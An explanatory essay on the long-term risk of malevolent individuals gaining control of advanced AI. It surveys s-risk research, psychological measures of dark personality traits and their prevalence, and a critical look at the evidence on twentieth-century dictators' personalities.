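# The risk of malevolent people controlling advanced AI, as studied by suffering-focused researchers

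## Where the concern came from and how the argument runs

Researchers on this topic use "malevolence" to mean a strong tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, the well-being of others. It varies by degree, since many people enjoy a rival's small embarrassment but very few would enjoy watching that rival being tortured. The risk is that someone near the far end of the scale comes to control a government, a company or a research project when advanced AI gives its owner far more power than any past ruler had. Such a person could do greater and longer-lasting harm than any dictator so far. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann made this case in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), and later discussion largely starts from their essay. Both had already written about the worst ways the future could go, and their concern grew out of that work.

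### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe four reasons people hold such views. Prioritarians think that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Others care about making existing people happy but see little value in adding more happy people, since never existing harms nobody. Many share the intuition that no amount of pleasure elsewhere can make up for torture. Buddhists and Epicureans have long treated happiness as the absence of suffering, so once suffering is gone, there is no further happiness to create. A classical utilitarian, by contrast, considers 10²⁰ miserable lives as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good, so a future with vast numbers of both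 can still be good overall if there are more happy lives.

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk, short for suffering risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. This scale is based on published guesses about space settlement. One estimate puts 10²⁵ minds around a single star, and humanity might eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in misery, they would suffer more than everyone in history combined.

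Definitions of s-risks differ in their details. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Lukas Gloor compare the suffering with the amount one should expect in the future, not the amount in the past. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires it to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, which excludes even today's factory farms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, which is an s-risk but hardly an existential risk. A cruel and permanent world dictatorship might well be both.

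People disagree about how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), guesses in its profile *S-risks* that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself. It adds that this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks. Althaus and Gloor answered this kind of doubt by arguing that each scenario may be improbable, but there are many of them, and people tend to underrate the chance that at least one item on a long list comes true. Their reply has some force if the scenarios are numerous and their probabilities are not all tiny, but nobody has good numbers for either.

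Most s-risk scenarios need technology that does not exist yet, such as the means to settle space or run artificial minds that can suffer. Researchers in this field expect much of it to come through transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Sotala and Gloor stress that a sufficiently capable AI could prevent s-risks as well as cause them. Much therefore depends on who directs it.

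Two organisations do much of this research. The Center on Long-Term Risk began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to the EA Forum's entry *Center on Long-Term Risk*, and took its present name in March 2020, a month before the malevolence essay came out. It researches worst-case outcomes from advanced AI and makes grants, and its staff say in *About us* that their primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering. Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the other organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, according to Sentientism's podcast episode *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*. Its researchers study the ethical views that give s-risks extra weight and practical ways to reduce those risks.

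### Deliberate harm in earlier writing

Before 2020, writers on s-risks mostly expected astronomical suffering to come about as a by-product. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) named several possible sources, none of which requires anyone to want others to suffer. Settlers might spread wild animals, whose lives are short and painful, to other planets. Scientists or AI systems might run simulations detailed enough to contain beings that feel pain. An AI might rely on huge numbers of subprograms that suffer as they work. Something nobody has thought of yet might be worse than all of these.

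Althaus and Gloor held much the same view in 2016. They focused mainly on indifferent AI, and the deliberate harm they discussed was extortion, in which one side of a conflict threatens to create suffering because only the other side cares about it. They mentioned sadists in passing, as a possible small exception to the rule that people prefer less suffering to more.

Sotala and Gloor devoted a section to cruelty. Romans watched gladiators die for entertainment, and many people today still want criminals to suffer badly. With better technology, a society with such tastes could keep prisoners alive for endless punishment, or fill its games with conscious characters who exist only to be hurt. Sotala and Gloor also discussed individuals and groups with a taste for inflicting pain, including one of the two Columbine school shooters and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which kidnapped and tortured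 defectors. In a scenario close to the later concern, the makers of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, instruct it to give every living human a planet or a galaxy to run without rules. Sotala and Gloor thought some of the new owners would almost certainly use the territory for widespread cruelty.

The same paper contains a good reason to downplay deliberate harm. Sotala and Gloor cite Ben West's argument that people are mostly lazy and only seldom evil. In his view, they tolerate factory farming because it produces meat efficiently, and they will drop it once something more efficient comes along. If West is right, technology tends to remove suffering by making it unnecessary. But his argument doesn't apply to people who want to cause suffering. If anything keeps such people from mattering much, it is that they are rare and seldom in charge. Althaus and Baumann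 later questioned the second assumption.

Baumann's own earlier work shows how the idea developed. His typology sorts s-risks into incidental ones, where suffering is a side effect; natural ones, such as wild-animal suffering on many planets; and agential ones, where somebody intends the harm. Under the agential heading he lists sadism, hatred between groups, vengeance, and threats in an escalating war. He hopes that sadism will be rare, and that law and social pressure might contain it. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, which he wrote in 2019 and the Center on Long-Term Risk put on its blog, Baumann turned from scenarios to the background conditions that make them likelier or worse. He named four:

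- advanced technological capabilities;
- a lack of effort to prevent s-risks;
- inadequate security and law enforcement;
- polarised and diverging values.

Baumann guessed that a world with all four risk factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that does well on some factors can partly make up for doing badly on another. His list does not include malevolent leaders as a separate factor. It treats people who want to hurt others mainly as a problem for the police, who can do little against the person who commands them. When he updated the typology in 2022, he described malevolent traits in powerful individuals as a key factor that makes agential s-risks worse, and gave Hitler and Stalin as examples.

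### The April 2020 essay

Althaus and Baumann published the essay on 29 April 2020 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main online discussion board. The Center on Long-Term Risk funded Althaus's work on it. The circle of researchers was small. Sotala and Gloor had thanked both men for feedback on the 2017 paper, and Gloor commented on the 2020 essay.

Their argument runs through five claims:

1. Some people have highly elevated malevolent traits.
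2. Such people often reach positions of power, perhaps more often than others do.
3. Once they are there, their personality changes what happens.
4. Advanced technology would make the harm larger and could make it permanent.
5. Some ways of keeping such people from power have had little attention, so extra work on them could achieve a lot.

Althaus and Baumann relied on psychologists' research into the "dark tetrad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism to show that malevolent people exist. They reserved the word "malevolent" for people who clearly show high levels of at least some of these traits. They worried most about people who also have self-control and social skill, because a patient psychopath can pass for a selfless public servant, whereas impulsive ones tend to end up in prison.

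In a heading, they wrote that malevolent people "often rise to power", and they named about a dozen dictators, from Mussolini to Pol Pot. In the text, they said only that such people *might* be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. The argument doesn't depend on overrepresentation. If malevolent people reached high office only as often as anyone else, a few would still get there, and one could be enough. Overrepresentation would make the problem larger and increase how much better selection of leaders could achieve.

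The argument depends on the claim that a leader's personality changes outcomes. If anyone in Stalin's position would have done what he did, choosing leaders by character is pointless. Althaus and Baumann raised the main difficulties with this claim themselves. Knowing that a leader did great harm may lead historians to find signs of malevolence that they would overlook in a leader who did good. Political instability and extremist ideology might also explain the atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann replied by comparing rulers who shared a system. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly held Stalin's ideology but did far less damage. They also argued from ordinary crime. Psychopathy strongly predicts murder, including calculated murder, so it would be odd if it played no part in mass killing. Both replies are suggestive, but neither settles how much of the harm was due to the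 leader's personality.

The argument connects malevolent leaders to the long-term future in two ways. First, they may create broad conditions that make many bad outcomes more likely. Althaus and Baumann conjectured that such leaders spread extremist ideologies, raise the risk of war between great powers, make a global totalitarian regime more probable, act recklessly in crises and weaken public institutions. Second, they may cause harm more directly, mostly through AI. A malevolent head of an AI project might ignore warning signs, and AI systems might pick up that person's readiness to make threats. In the worst case, someone like Hitler or Stalin would have an obedient AI and a way to live forever as software, and nobody could restrain or replace him. This scenario does not require the AI to malfunction. Much AI safety research aims to make AI do what the people in charge of it intend, but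 even complete success at that would give no protection if the person in charge were a sadist.

Althaus and Baumann argued that work on malevolence is neglected compared with work against dangerous ideologies. They conceded that these ideologies have plausibly shaped history much more than individual leaders' personalities have, and could pose greater risks in future too. But tens of millions of people already oppose those ideologies or work for political stability and the rule of law, so many of the most cost-effective measures have probably been tried. Althaus and Baumann also anticipated the objection that parents, cultures and religions have always tried to make people less evil. They replied that their own proposals were more targeted and might reach further. This reply fits their political proposals less well, because they granted that earlier generations had already found and adopted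 many of the promising measures, including democracy and the separation of powers. The neglect they described is mainly in psychology and its uses: measuring malevolence in people who hide it, screening candidates for powerful positions, and preparing for technologies that could copy or alter human personalities.

Althaus and Baumann called the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to the broad conditions "fairly weak" and were only somewhat confident in those connections. They thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess the long-term effects of past dictators, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. For example, the Second World War may have made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations. They described the specific AI scenarios as necessarily speculative but found it clear that malevolent leaders pose a serious threat to humanity's long-term future.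 They also judged that keeping such people from power is good on almost any moral view.

These positions are compatible, because one can be unsure how a danger would play out and still think a precaution worthwhile, particularly if it helps in many different cases. Sotala and Gloor had urged people with different values to look for work that lowers the risk of extinction without raising the risk of astronomical suffering, or the reverse. Keeping malevolent people from power seems to fit, since such leaders could cause extinction through recklessness or something worse through sadism. But this argument depends heavily on the precautions being safe and needing few resources, and Althaus and Baumann admitted that some of theirs carry severe risks of misuse. They also didn't claim to solve everything, and wrote that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality,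 indifference and failures to coordinate.

### Reception

The essay won the $500 second prize for EA Forum posts from April 2020. Gertler (2020), in *EA Forum Prize*, wrote that other people had discussed totalitarian political systems, but that he had not before seen a similar treatment of the individuals who might build them. He praised the essay's mix of history and psychology, and jokingly proposed the name "M-risk". The essay has 352 points and 96 comments on the forum. The EA Forum's entry *Risks from malevolent actors* links to only a handful of later posts about malevolence itself, and the highest-scoring of them, a long piece that Althaus published in October 2024, has 109 points.

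80,000 Hours used to rate the problem higher than it does now. The forum entry, last edited in September 2022, quotes it as calling malevolent actors a "potential highest priority area", meaning an issue that could rank among the top global problems if somebody examined it more thoroughly. 80,000 Hours' profile *Risks from malevolent actors* now rates the problem "Sometimes recommended", the same as s-risks in general. 80,000 Hours still thinks that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priority areas. It is also unsure how large the problem is compared with others, and it knows of very little work on it. It labels the profile "exploratory", so the lower rating doesn't show that anyone studied the argument closely and rejected it.

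The Center on Long-Term Risk now concentrates on the AI systems themselves. Its *Research* page lists two agendas that cover most of its present work. One is about how harmful personas arise in language models, and the other is about ways of bargaining that would avoid the worst results of conflict between AI systems, both for the systems and for everyone else affected.

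## What malevolence means and how common it is

Althaus and Baumann relied on psychologists who had studied malevolence far more often in prisoners, patients and students than in rulers. Althaus and two co-authors returned to this research in *What is malevolence?* (2024), which defines malevolence as disvaluing or failing to value other people's well-being. This definition covers both a torturer who enjoys his work and an official who never thinks about the people his orders hurt. It also makes almost everyone slightly malevolent, since almost everyone cares more about themselves than about strangers. Estimates of how many people are malevolent therefore vary a great deal with the threshold chosen.

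### The dark tetrad

In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams gave the name "dark triad" to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Other researchers later added sadism, which made it a tetrad. They usually measure the traits by asking people how far they agree with short statements:

- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends, with little regard for morality. A typical statement is "It's wise to keep track of information that you can use against people later."
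- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, along with a strong need for admiration. A typical statement is "I have some exceptional qualities."
- Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. A typical statement is "People who mess with me always regret it."
- Sadism is the enjoyment of other people's suffering, whether one causes it or only watches. A typical statement is "I like to hurt people."

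Many harmless people would agree with the narcissism statement, some of them correctly, so psychologists look at the total score across many such statements.

These totals have some connection with behaviour. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports two experiments. In the first, people with high sadism scores volunteered to kill bugs more often than others did. In the second, sadism scores predicted unprovoked aggression against another person. Dark triad scores also predicted this aggression when it was easy.

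The traits overlap, and psychologists disagree about whether they are four separate traits. In *Screening for Dark Personalities*, Paulhus and colleagues (2020) tried to separate them with a new 28-item questionnaire, the Short Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism and psychopathy had correlated at 0.58 on average in earlier studies, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With the new questionnaire, they correlated at about 0.3. Part of the overlap may come from age, since people tend to become less malevolent as they get older. In one online sample, the typical correlation between the four traits was 0.45, but only 0.27 among people under 25.

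Separating sadism from psychopathy was harder. Paulhus and colleagues removed statements about physical cruelty, including "I like to hurt people", because they overlapped too much with psychopathy. The statements that worked best were about watching violent sports, violent films and fist fights. The resulting scale separates the two traits more clearly, but it mostly measures enjoyment of watching violence, which may be a poor predictor of who would order torture.

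According to Paulhus and colleagues, psychopaths are indifferent to suffering and may use cruelty as a tool, whereas sadists find cruelty rewarding in itself. The distinction matters because a sadistic ruler, unlike an indifferent one, has a reason to keep hurting people after it stops being useful.

### The Dark Factor

In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all dark traits express one underlying disposition, the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. People high in D pursue their own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing other people's losses. The benefit can be money, status, pleasure or a feeling of superiority. They also hold beliefs that they use to justify their behaviour, for example that the world is a jungle or that stupid people deserve exploitation.

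The idea comes from intelligence research. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor of intelligence, *g*. To extract D, researchers ask many people to rate statements from several dark-trait questionnaires and calculate how strongly the answers to each pair of statements correlate. They then fit a model in which every answer has three parts:

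answer = *a* × D + *b* × T + *e*

Here D is the person's level of the general factor, T is whatever is peculiar to one trait, such as narcissism, and *e* is everything else, including chance. The weights *a* and *b*, called loadings, differ from statement to statement. Researchers assume that D, T and *e* are unrelated. If so, answers to a narcissism statement and a sadism statement can correlate only through D. When everything is on a standard scale, their correlation equals the product of their two *a* loadings. Two narcissism statements also share T, which adds the product of their *b* loadings. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations.

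Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, measured D, the dark core, using statements about 12 dark traits and more than 165,000 people, most of whom had come to the researchers' website after media coverage. In a pool of 118 statements the average loading on D was 0.52, so typical statements about two different traits should correlate at about 0.27. D accounted for 78% of the variation that the statements had in common, but that figure leaves out the variation they did not share, which was much of the total. The strongest single factor in the same pool explained 30% of all the variation.

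Moshagen and colleagues then selected the 70 statements that measured D best and made shorter versions with 35 and 16 statements. Scores on the shortest version, D16, correlate at 0.95 with scores on the full one. Half of the D16 statements are reversed, so that people who agree with everything do not get high scores. When 77 people answered again about five weeks later, their two D16 scores correlated at 0.90.

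A general factor appears whenever all the scales in a set correlate positively, so its existence does not prove that a single disposition causes the traits. Better evidence is that D predicts behavior. Moshagen and colleagues let people skip a tedious task if they reported tossing two heads in private, and those with higher D scores were more likely to lie about it (a correlation of 0.34). They were also less generous when dividing money with a stranger (0.43), and more willing to give up some of their own money to leave the stranger with even less (0.22). This last choice is the closest to malevolence in the ordinary sense, but D predicted it least well, accounting for only about 5% of the differences between people.

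In earlier studies by the same group, D predicted people's dark traits four years later, and adding the separate traits to D rarely improved predictions of behaviour. Paulhus and colleagues still prefer to treat the traits separately. They suspect that if the traits have something in common, it is a low level of Honesty-Humility, one of six broad traits in a standard model of personality.

D leaves out some of what makes a person dangerous. Moshagen and colleagues dropped statements about poor self-control because failing to plan ahead or wanting quick rewards does not in itself mean harming others. They mostly kept the hostile, exploitative side of narcissism and left out the outgoing, assertive side. Leaving out self-control makes D more useful for studying patient, calculating people, but assertiveness may help such people win power. Two people can also have the same D score even if one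 does not notice the harm they do and the other enjoys it.

### The Psychopathy Checklist and strategic malevolence

The standard test for psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A clinician interviews the person, reads their case files and scores 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. Most researchers count people who score 30 or more as psychopaths, and some use 25 for a milder form. The items form two groups. Factor 1 covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and Factor 2 covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals.

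Althaus and Baumann argued that people who score high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2 are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both. A callous person who is not impulsive can build alliances, lie consistently and delay cruelty until nobody can punish it. Althaus and Baumann called this combination "strategic malevolence" and asked for more research on it.

This idea fits experiments by Jones and Paulhus (2017), which Moshagen and colleagues describe. People high in any of the dark triad traits tended to cheat when they were unlikely to get caught, but when punishment was likely, only psychopathy still predicted cheating. Some people with dark traits evidently weigh the risk of getting caught, at least when the stakes are small.

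The Checklist is badly suited to finding such people. Each item adds at most two points, so someone who scores zero on six of the 20 cannot reach 30, however callous they are. Hare developed the Checklist with prisoners, and three items concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* that it gives crime more weight than the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley did in the 1940s, although Hare built on Cleckley's description. Cleckley thought that many psychopaths look normal and that some never break the law.

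Clinics miss them for a similar reason. Doctors diagnose a personality disorder when it causes somebody severe problems, or when a crime leads to compulsory treatment. Callous people who are calm and successful have little reason to see a therapist, and courts seldom convict them of anything. They also have good reason to lie on questionnaires. Some may not be lying, according to Althaus and his co-authors, since narcissists often believe their own story. The co-authors' example is Amy Carlson, a cult leader who claimed to be a deity called "Mother God". At least twice, once in tears before her followers, she admitted to being an ordinary human, which suggests she was sincere the rest of the time.

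Nobody knows how many people are highly callous but not impulsive. Callous people are usually also impulsive, which Althaus and his co-authors find somewhat reassuring because impulsive people have more trouble gaining and keeping power. They list the number of exceptions as an open question. The idea of strategic malevolence is also hard to test. If the most dangerous people leave no trace, a clean record doesn't show that someone is safe, and failing to find such people doesn't count against the idea. Researchers would need a measure that works on people who are hiding their malevolence.

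### Estimates of prevalence

Sanz-García and colleagues combined 15 studies with 11,497 adults, none of whom the original researchers had recruited in prisons or clinics. Their estimates of how many people are psychopaths differ widely between groups and instruments:

| Group or instrument | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples and instruments | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
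| Psychopathy Checklist and its versions | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Workers in certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

For comparison, 15.7% of male prisoners and 10.3% of female prisoners in North America reach the Checklist's cut-off of 30.

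The overall figure of 4.5% is an average of results that ranged from 0% to 21%. Seven of the 16 samples consisted mainly of students, who had high rates, so the community figure of 1.9% is probably a better guide to ordinary adults. Althaus and his co-authors think 4.5% is more relevant to the long-term future than 1.2%, because they believe the Checklist overemphasises crime. This is a fair criticism, but the choice of instrument may not explain the gap between the two figures. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed instrument and sample type together, only sample type remained statistically significant, although the instrument came close.

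The 12.9% figure is the most striking but the least reliable. It comes from three studies of 668 people in total: 203 American managers and executives, 261 members of an Australian organisation for purchasing and supply professionals, and 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom held junior jobs. Sanz-García and colleagues advise caution about the figure, and it isn't an estimate for people with great power.

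Both Australian studies also show how much a rate can depend on the cut-off. The researchers used T scores, a scale on which the reference group has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They counted people above 70 in the advertising agency and people at 65 or more among the purchasing professionals. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference group will be above 70 and 6.7% above 65, whatever the group is like. Researchers can use such a study to show that one group scores higher than another, but not to find out how many psychopaths there are, because their choice of cut-off partly determines the number. Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, with no natural cut-off.

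In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to the same 682 adults. They gave the adults a general personality test and counted those who scored at least one standard deviation from the average on several relevant traits at once. The rates were low under all six.

Estimates of how common narcissistic personality disorder is also depend on how much distress or impairment the diagnosis requires. Psychiatrists diagnose it when a person has at least five of nine symptoms. *What is malevolence?* compares two estimates from one survey of 43,093 American adults. Trull and colleagues (2010) required at least one of the symptoms to cause problems in the person's social life or work, and estimated 6.2%. A stricter rule, under which every symptom that counts must cause distress or impairment,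 gives 1.0%. Winsper and colleagues (2020) used the lower number when they combined several studies, and their overall estimate was 1.9%, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 5.6%. Althaus and his co-authors consider this estimate too low for their purposes because they worry most about narcissists whose traits cause them no trouble, and even the looser rule excludes those people.

### What 37,000 people answered

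Questionnaire answers avoid the need for a diagnosis. Althaus and his co-authors looked at the largest public set of D16 answers, from over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries, and reported simple percentages without adjusting for how representative the respondents were:

- 16.7% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to "make some people suffer", even at the price of going to hell with them.
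- 21.1% would take a punch if someone they disliked then received two.
- 11.8% rejected the statement "Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable".
- 11.4% rejected the statement "It is hard for me to see someone suffering".
- 14.5% strongly agreed that it is wise to collect information for later use against people.

Althaus and his co-authors conclude that a worryingly large minority of people have sadistic preferences towards at least some others. They accept that perhaps 4% of respondents answered insincerely, but think people have more reason to hide such preferences than to invent them.

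The statement about hell could mean several things, however. Someone who agrees may be thinking of the man who abused their sister, or of a war criminal, and may have no wish to hurt anybody else. Someone who doesn't believe in hell can agree without believing that anyone will go there. The words fit hatred or a desire for revenge at least as well as pleasure in pain, and agreement doesn't show what the person would do if they had the chance. Althaus and his co-authors ask for research on how people understand these statements, and for more data on behaviour. The 16.7% figure is convincing evidence that many people can imagine wanting somebody to suffer, but it is almost certainly much too high as an estimate of how many people are sadists.

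Consistently dark answers are rarer. More than two million people have taken a D questionnaire on the researchers' website, and about 3% of them averaged at least 4 out of 5, the score someone would get by agreeing with every dark statement and disagreeing with every kind one. Althaus and his co-authors would find such answers concerning in anyone with significant influence over transformative AI. Visitors to a website about dark personality are not a random sample, but misreading one sentence is less likely to explain an average across the whole questionnaire.

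### Spite, retribution and combinations of traits

The tetrad doesn't cover every reason for wanting others to suffer. Spiteful people make themselves worse off to harm others, as in the question about punches. They don't have to enjoy it or think their victim deserves it. Vengeful people want to repay a wrong. In 2021, about 12% of respondents to a long-running German household survey said they take revenge if they suffer a serious wrong.

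Retributivism, the view that wrongdoers ought to suffer because they deserve it, whether or not punishment deters crime, is harder to classify. Althaus and his co-authors treat it as a moral position rather than a personality trait, because a gentle person can reach it by argument. Yet it still seems partly malevolent by their own definition, because retributivists disvalue some people's well-being. Counting it as malevolence makes malevolence extremely common and the word much less useful for identifying dangerous leaders. But if it doesn't count, a ruler who sincerely believes that millions of sinners deserve torment will pass a test for dark traits.

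Another proposal is to study combinations of traits. Latent profile analysis sorts people into groups with similar scores across several scales, so it can pick out people who are extreme on one trait and average on another. Boduszek and colleagues used it to identify a highly psychopathic group among 3,281 British adults and students. To find the people who concern Althaus and Baumann, researchers would look for a group that is very callous, not impulsive, and ambitious and hard-working enough to rise to power. Psychiatrists already have at least one profile of this kind, "malignant narcissism", which Otto Kernberg described in 1984. It combines narcissistic personality disorder with antisocial behaviour, a paranoid outlook and a sadism that the person is comfortable with.

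Combinations of traits match the concern better than any single score does, but researchers would need very large samples to study them, because a combination is rarer than any of its traits alone. Nobody has measured how common the feared combination is. Even if only one adult in a thousand had it, that would be roughly six million people worldwide, so rarity alone offers little protection.

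## The personalities of twentieth-century dictators as evidence

Writers who call Hitler, Stalin and Mao malevolent rely on biographies, memoirs, official documents and the judgements of people who never examined them. None of the three completed a questionnaire about dark traits, and few psychologists would trust their answers if they had. The quality of the sources matters because these dictators are Althaus and Baumann's main evidence that extremely malevolent people can gain almost unlimited power. There is very strong evidence that the three men were callous but much weaker evidence that they enjoyed cruelty, and some of the best-known stories depend on a single doubtful witness.

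### The stories and where they come from

Althaus and Baumann write that Stalin turned on his friends, gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered victims' loved ones to watch. They write that Mao's victims often suffered according to his detailed instructions, and that he enjoyed watching torture. Their example of Hitler's sadism is the filming of executions in 1944. They also treat the three men's personality cults as signs of "colossal narcissism". They mention Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il only in a list of other dictators with obviously malevolent traits.

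For Stalin, they cite a book by Jablow Hershman and Julian Lieb and an article by the political scientist Betty Glad. Glad's *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002) draws on older biographies and memoirs, so its stories are only as reliable as those sources. Some are well supported. Glad repeats the historian Robert Conquest's statement that Stalin approved 3,167 death sentences on one day in December 1937 and then watched a film. Since the Soviet archives opened, researchers have published hundreds of death lists that Stalin signed, and a telegram from January 1939 in which he defended "physical pressure" on prisoners.

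The stories about Stalin enjoying his victims' suffering are less reliable. In one that Glad retells, Stalin laughed helplessly at a party while someone imitated Zinoviev, his old comrade, begging for mercy on the way to execution. The story comes from Alexander Orlov, a secret police officer who defected in 1938. Orlov was in Spain at the time, so at best he heard about it from someone else.

The story that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of executions in 1944 has several citations, but they all lead back to Albert Speer, his architect and armaments minister. After the failed attempt on Hitler's life that July, the regime hanged the first eight plotters at Plötzensee prison in Berlin, and cameramen filmed their deaths. Althaus and Baumann cite Glad for the executions and John Toland's 1976 biography for what came next. Glad also cites Toland, who quotes Speer: "Hitler loved the film and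 had it shown over and over again". Speer spent his later years persuading readers that he had been a decent man among criminals, and historians have caught him in many falsehoods. In his memoirs, he wrote that he saw photographs of the hanged men on Hitler's map table and made an excuse to avoid a screening at headquarters, but he did not say that he had seen Hitler watch the film. The hangings are good evidence that Hitler was vengeful, but the evidence that he enjoyed the suffering depends on Speer's claim about the repeated viewing.

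The claim that Mao enjoyed torture comes from Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005). They worked on the book for more than a decade, interviewed hundreds of people and used Russian archives. Many newspaper reviewers admired it, but specialists were harsher. The political scientist Andrew Nathan followed up some of the references for the *London Review of Books* and complained that many sources were impossible to check, some claims were speculation and others were false. Gregor Benton and Lin Chun later collected critical reviews by other scholars in *Was Mao Really a Monster?*. Chang also had personal reasons to hate Mao, since his followers persecuted her parents during the Cultural Revolution. That is a reason to want a second source for any story about Mao's private pleasures, though it doesn't make her wrong.

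The other historian they cite on Mao's cruelty, Frank Dikötter, worked in Chinese party archives. His critics accept most of his documents but dispute some of his readings. The best-known dispute concerns Mao's remark in 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Dikötter took it as evidence of Mao's attitude to the famine, but Anthony Garnaut and others argue that Mao was speaking figuratively about cancelling industrial projects. Neither dispute changes the fact that tens of millions of people starved and Mao purged the defence minister who had criticised the policies responsible. This shows that Mao gave little weight to other people's lives, whether or not he liked to watch them suffer.

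The evidence on the other dictators varies as much. Glad writes only that, "according to some accounts", Saddam Hussein personally tortured prisoners in 1963. There is better evidence from 1979, when he had cameras film a party meeting at which guards led away the men he accused of treason. But he circulated the footage to frighten others, so it shows calculation at least as clearly as pleasure. Pol Pot's personality is harder to judge. People who knew him as a young teacher remembered a gentle, smiling man. He may have been very good at hiding malevolence, or an unremarkable person with a murderous ideology, and we can't tell which from stories about his manners.

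Personality cults are ambiguous evidence of narcissism. A ruler may order statues of himself because he craves admiration, or because forced public praise makes it harder for people who despise him to find one another. Althaus and Baumann cite Dikötter's book on dictators as evidence of narcissism, but in an interview for the Hoover Institution, Dikötter discusses the cult, along with fear and lies, as a means of controlling what people do and think. Both explanations can be true of the same ruler, but if a cult is useful to any dictator, its existence reveals little about a particular dictator's character.

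### Glad on narcissism and absolute power

Glad tried to explain why men shrewd enough to win absolute power so often endanger it afterwards. She concluded that ruthless realism explains part of the behaviour of Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein, but that they are better described as narcissists with severely deficient consciences. A realist would follow Machiavelli's advice to a new ruler, which was to use whatever cruelty he needed to secure his position and then moderate it, because a ruler who grows steadily crueller makes needless enemies. All three men became more brutal after they were secure.

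Glad calls this character malignant narcissism, a syndrome Kernberg described. In her account, the narcissism hides deep feelings of inferiority, and such a person seeks power to build a world that confirms his grand view of himself.

A malevolent person might not get far in an orderly society, but in a chaotic one his defects help him. He deceives and intimidates people without guilt. He is certain when everyone else is confused, and he can present his lawbreaking as resistance to a corrupt order, as Hitler did with the Weimar Republic. While he still has rivals who can punish his mistakes, he also has to pay attention to facts.

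Once a tyrant has beaten his opponents, nobody can correct him, and he begins to act on fantasies he used to keep in check. Power doesn't cure his feeling of inferiority, so he needs ever more proof of his greatness, and any setback feels like an insult. Rosenthal's *Narcissism and Leadership*, a review of research on narcissistic leaders, quotes Glad's description of how the tyrant then commits cruelties "that serve no political purpose", misjudges reality and overreaches abroad. These actions create real enemies, who seem to confirm his suspicions and make him more paranoid. How his career ends depends on his political and social situation.

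Glad's best examples come from 1941. Stalin dismissed warnings of a German attack from his own intelligence service, his commanders, Churchill and even the German ambassador. Hitler opened a second front against the Soviet Union, and later raged at a general for bringing him high estimates of Soviet tank production. Both men misjudged the facts, but terror could produce the same errors in a ruler without a narcissistic personality, because officials who fear being shot for disloyalty soon tell him what he wants to hear.

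Her choice of cases is also a problem. An anonymous blog post, Talentcel and Narcissism Research's *Part 2; Narcissism and Deliberate Withholding*, quotes the article at length, including her definition of a tyrant as someone who rules without law, looks to his own advantage and uses extreme cruelty. She surveyed tyrants in Herodotus, Plutarch, Gibbon and others, and found nearly all of them grandiose, insecure, extraordinarily cruel and eventually out of touch with reality. Because cruelty was part of her definition, she was bound to find it. The ancient authors were also often writing moral tales about bad rulers.

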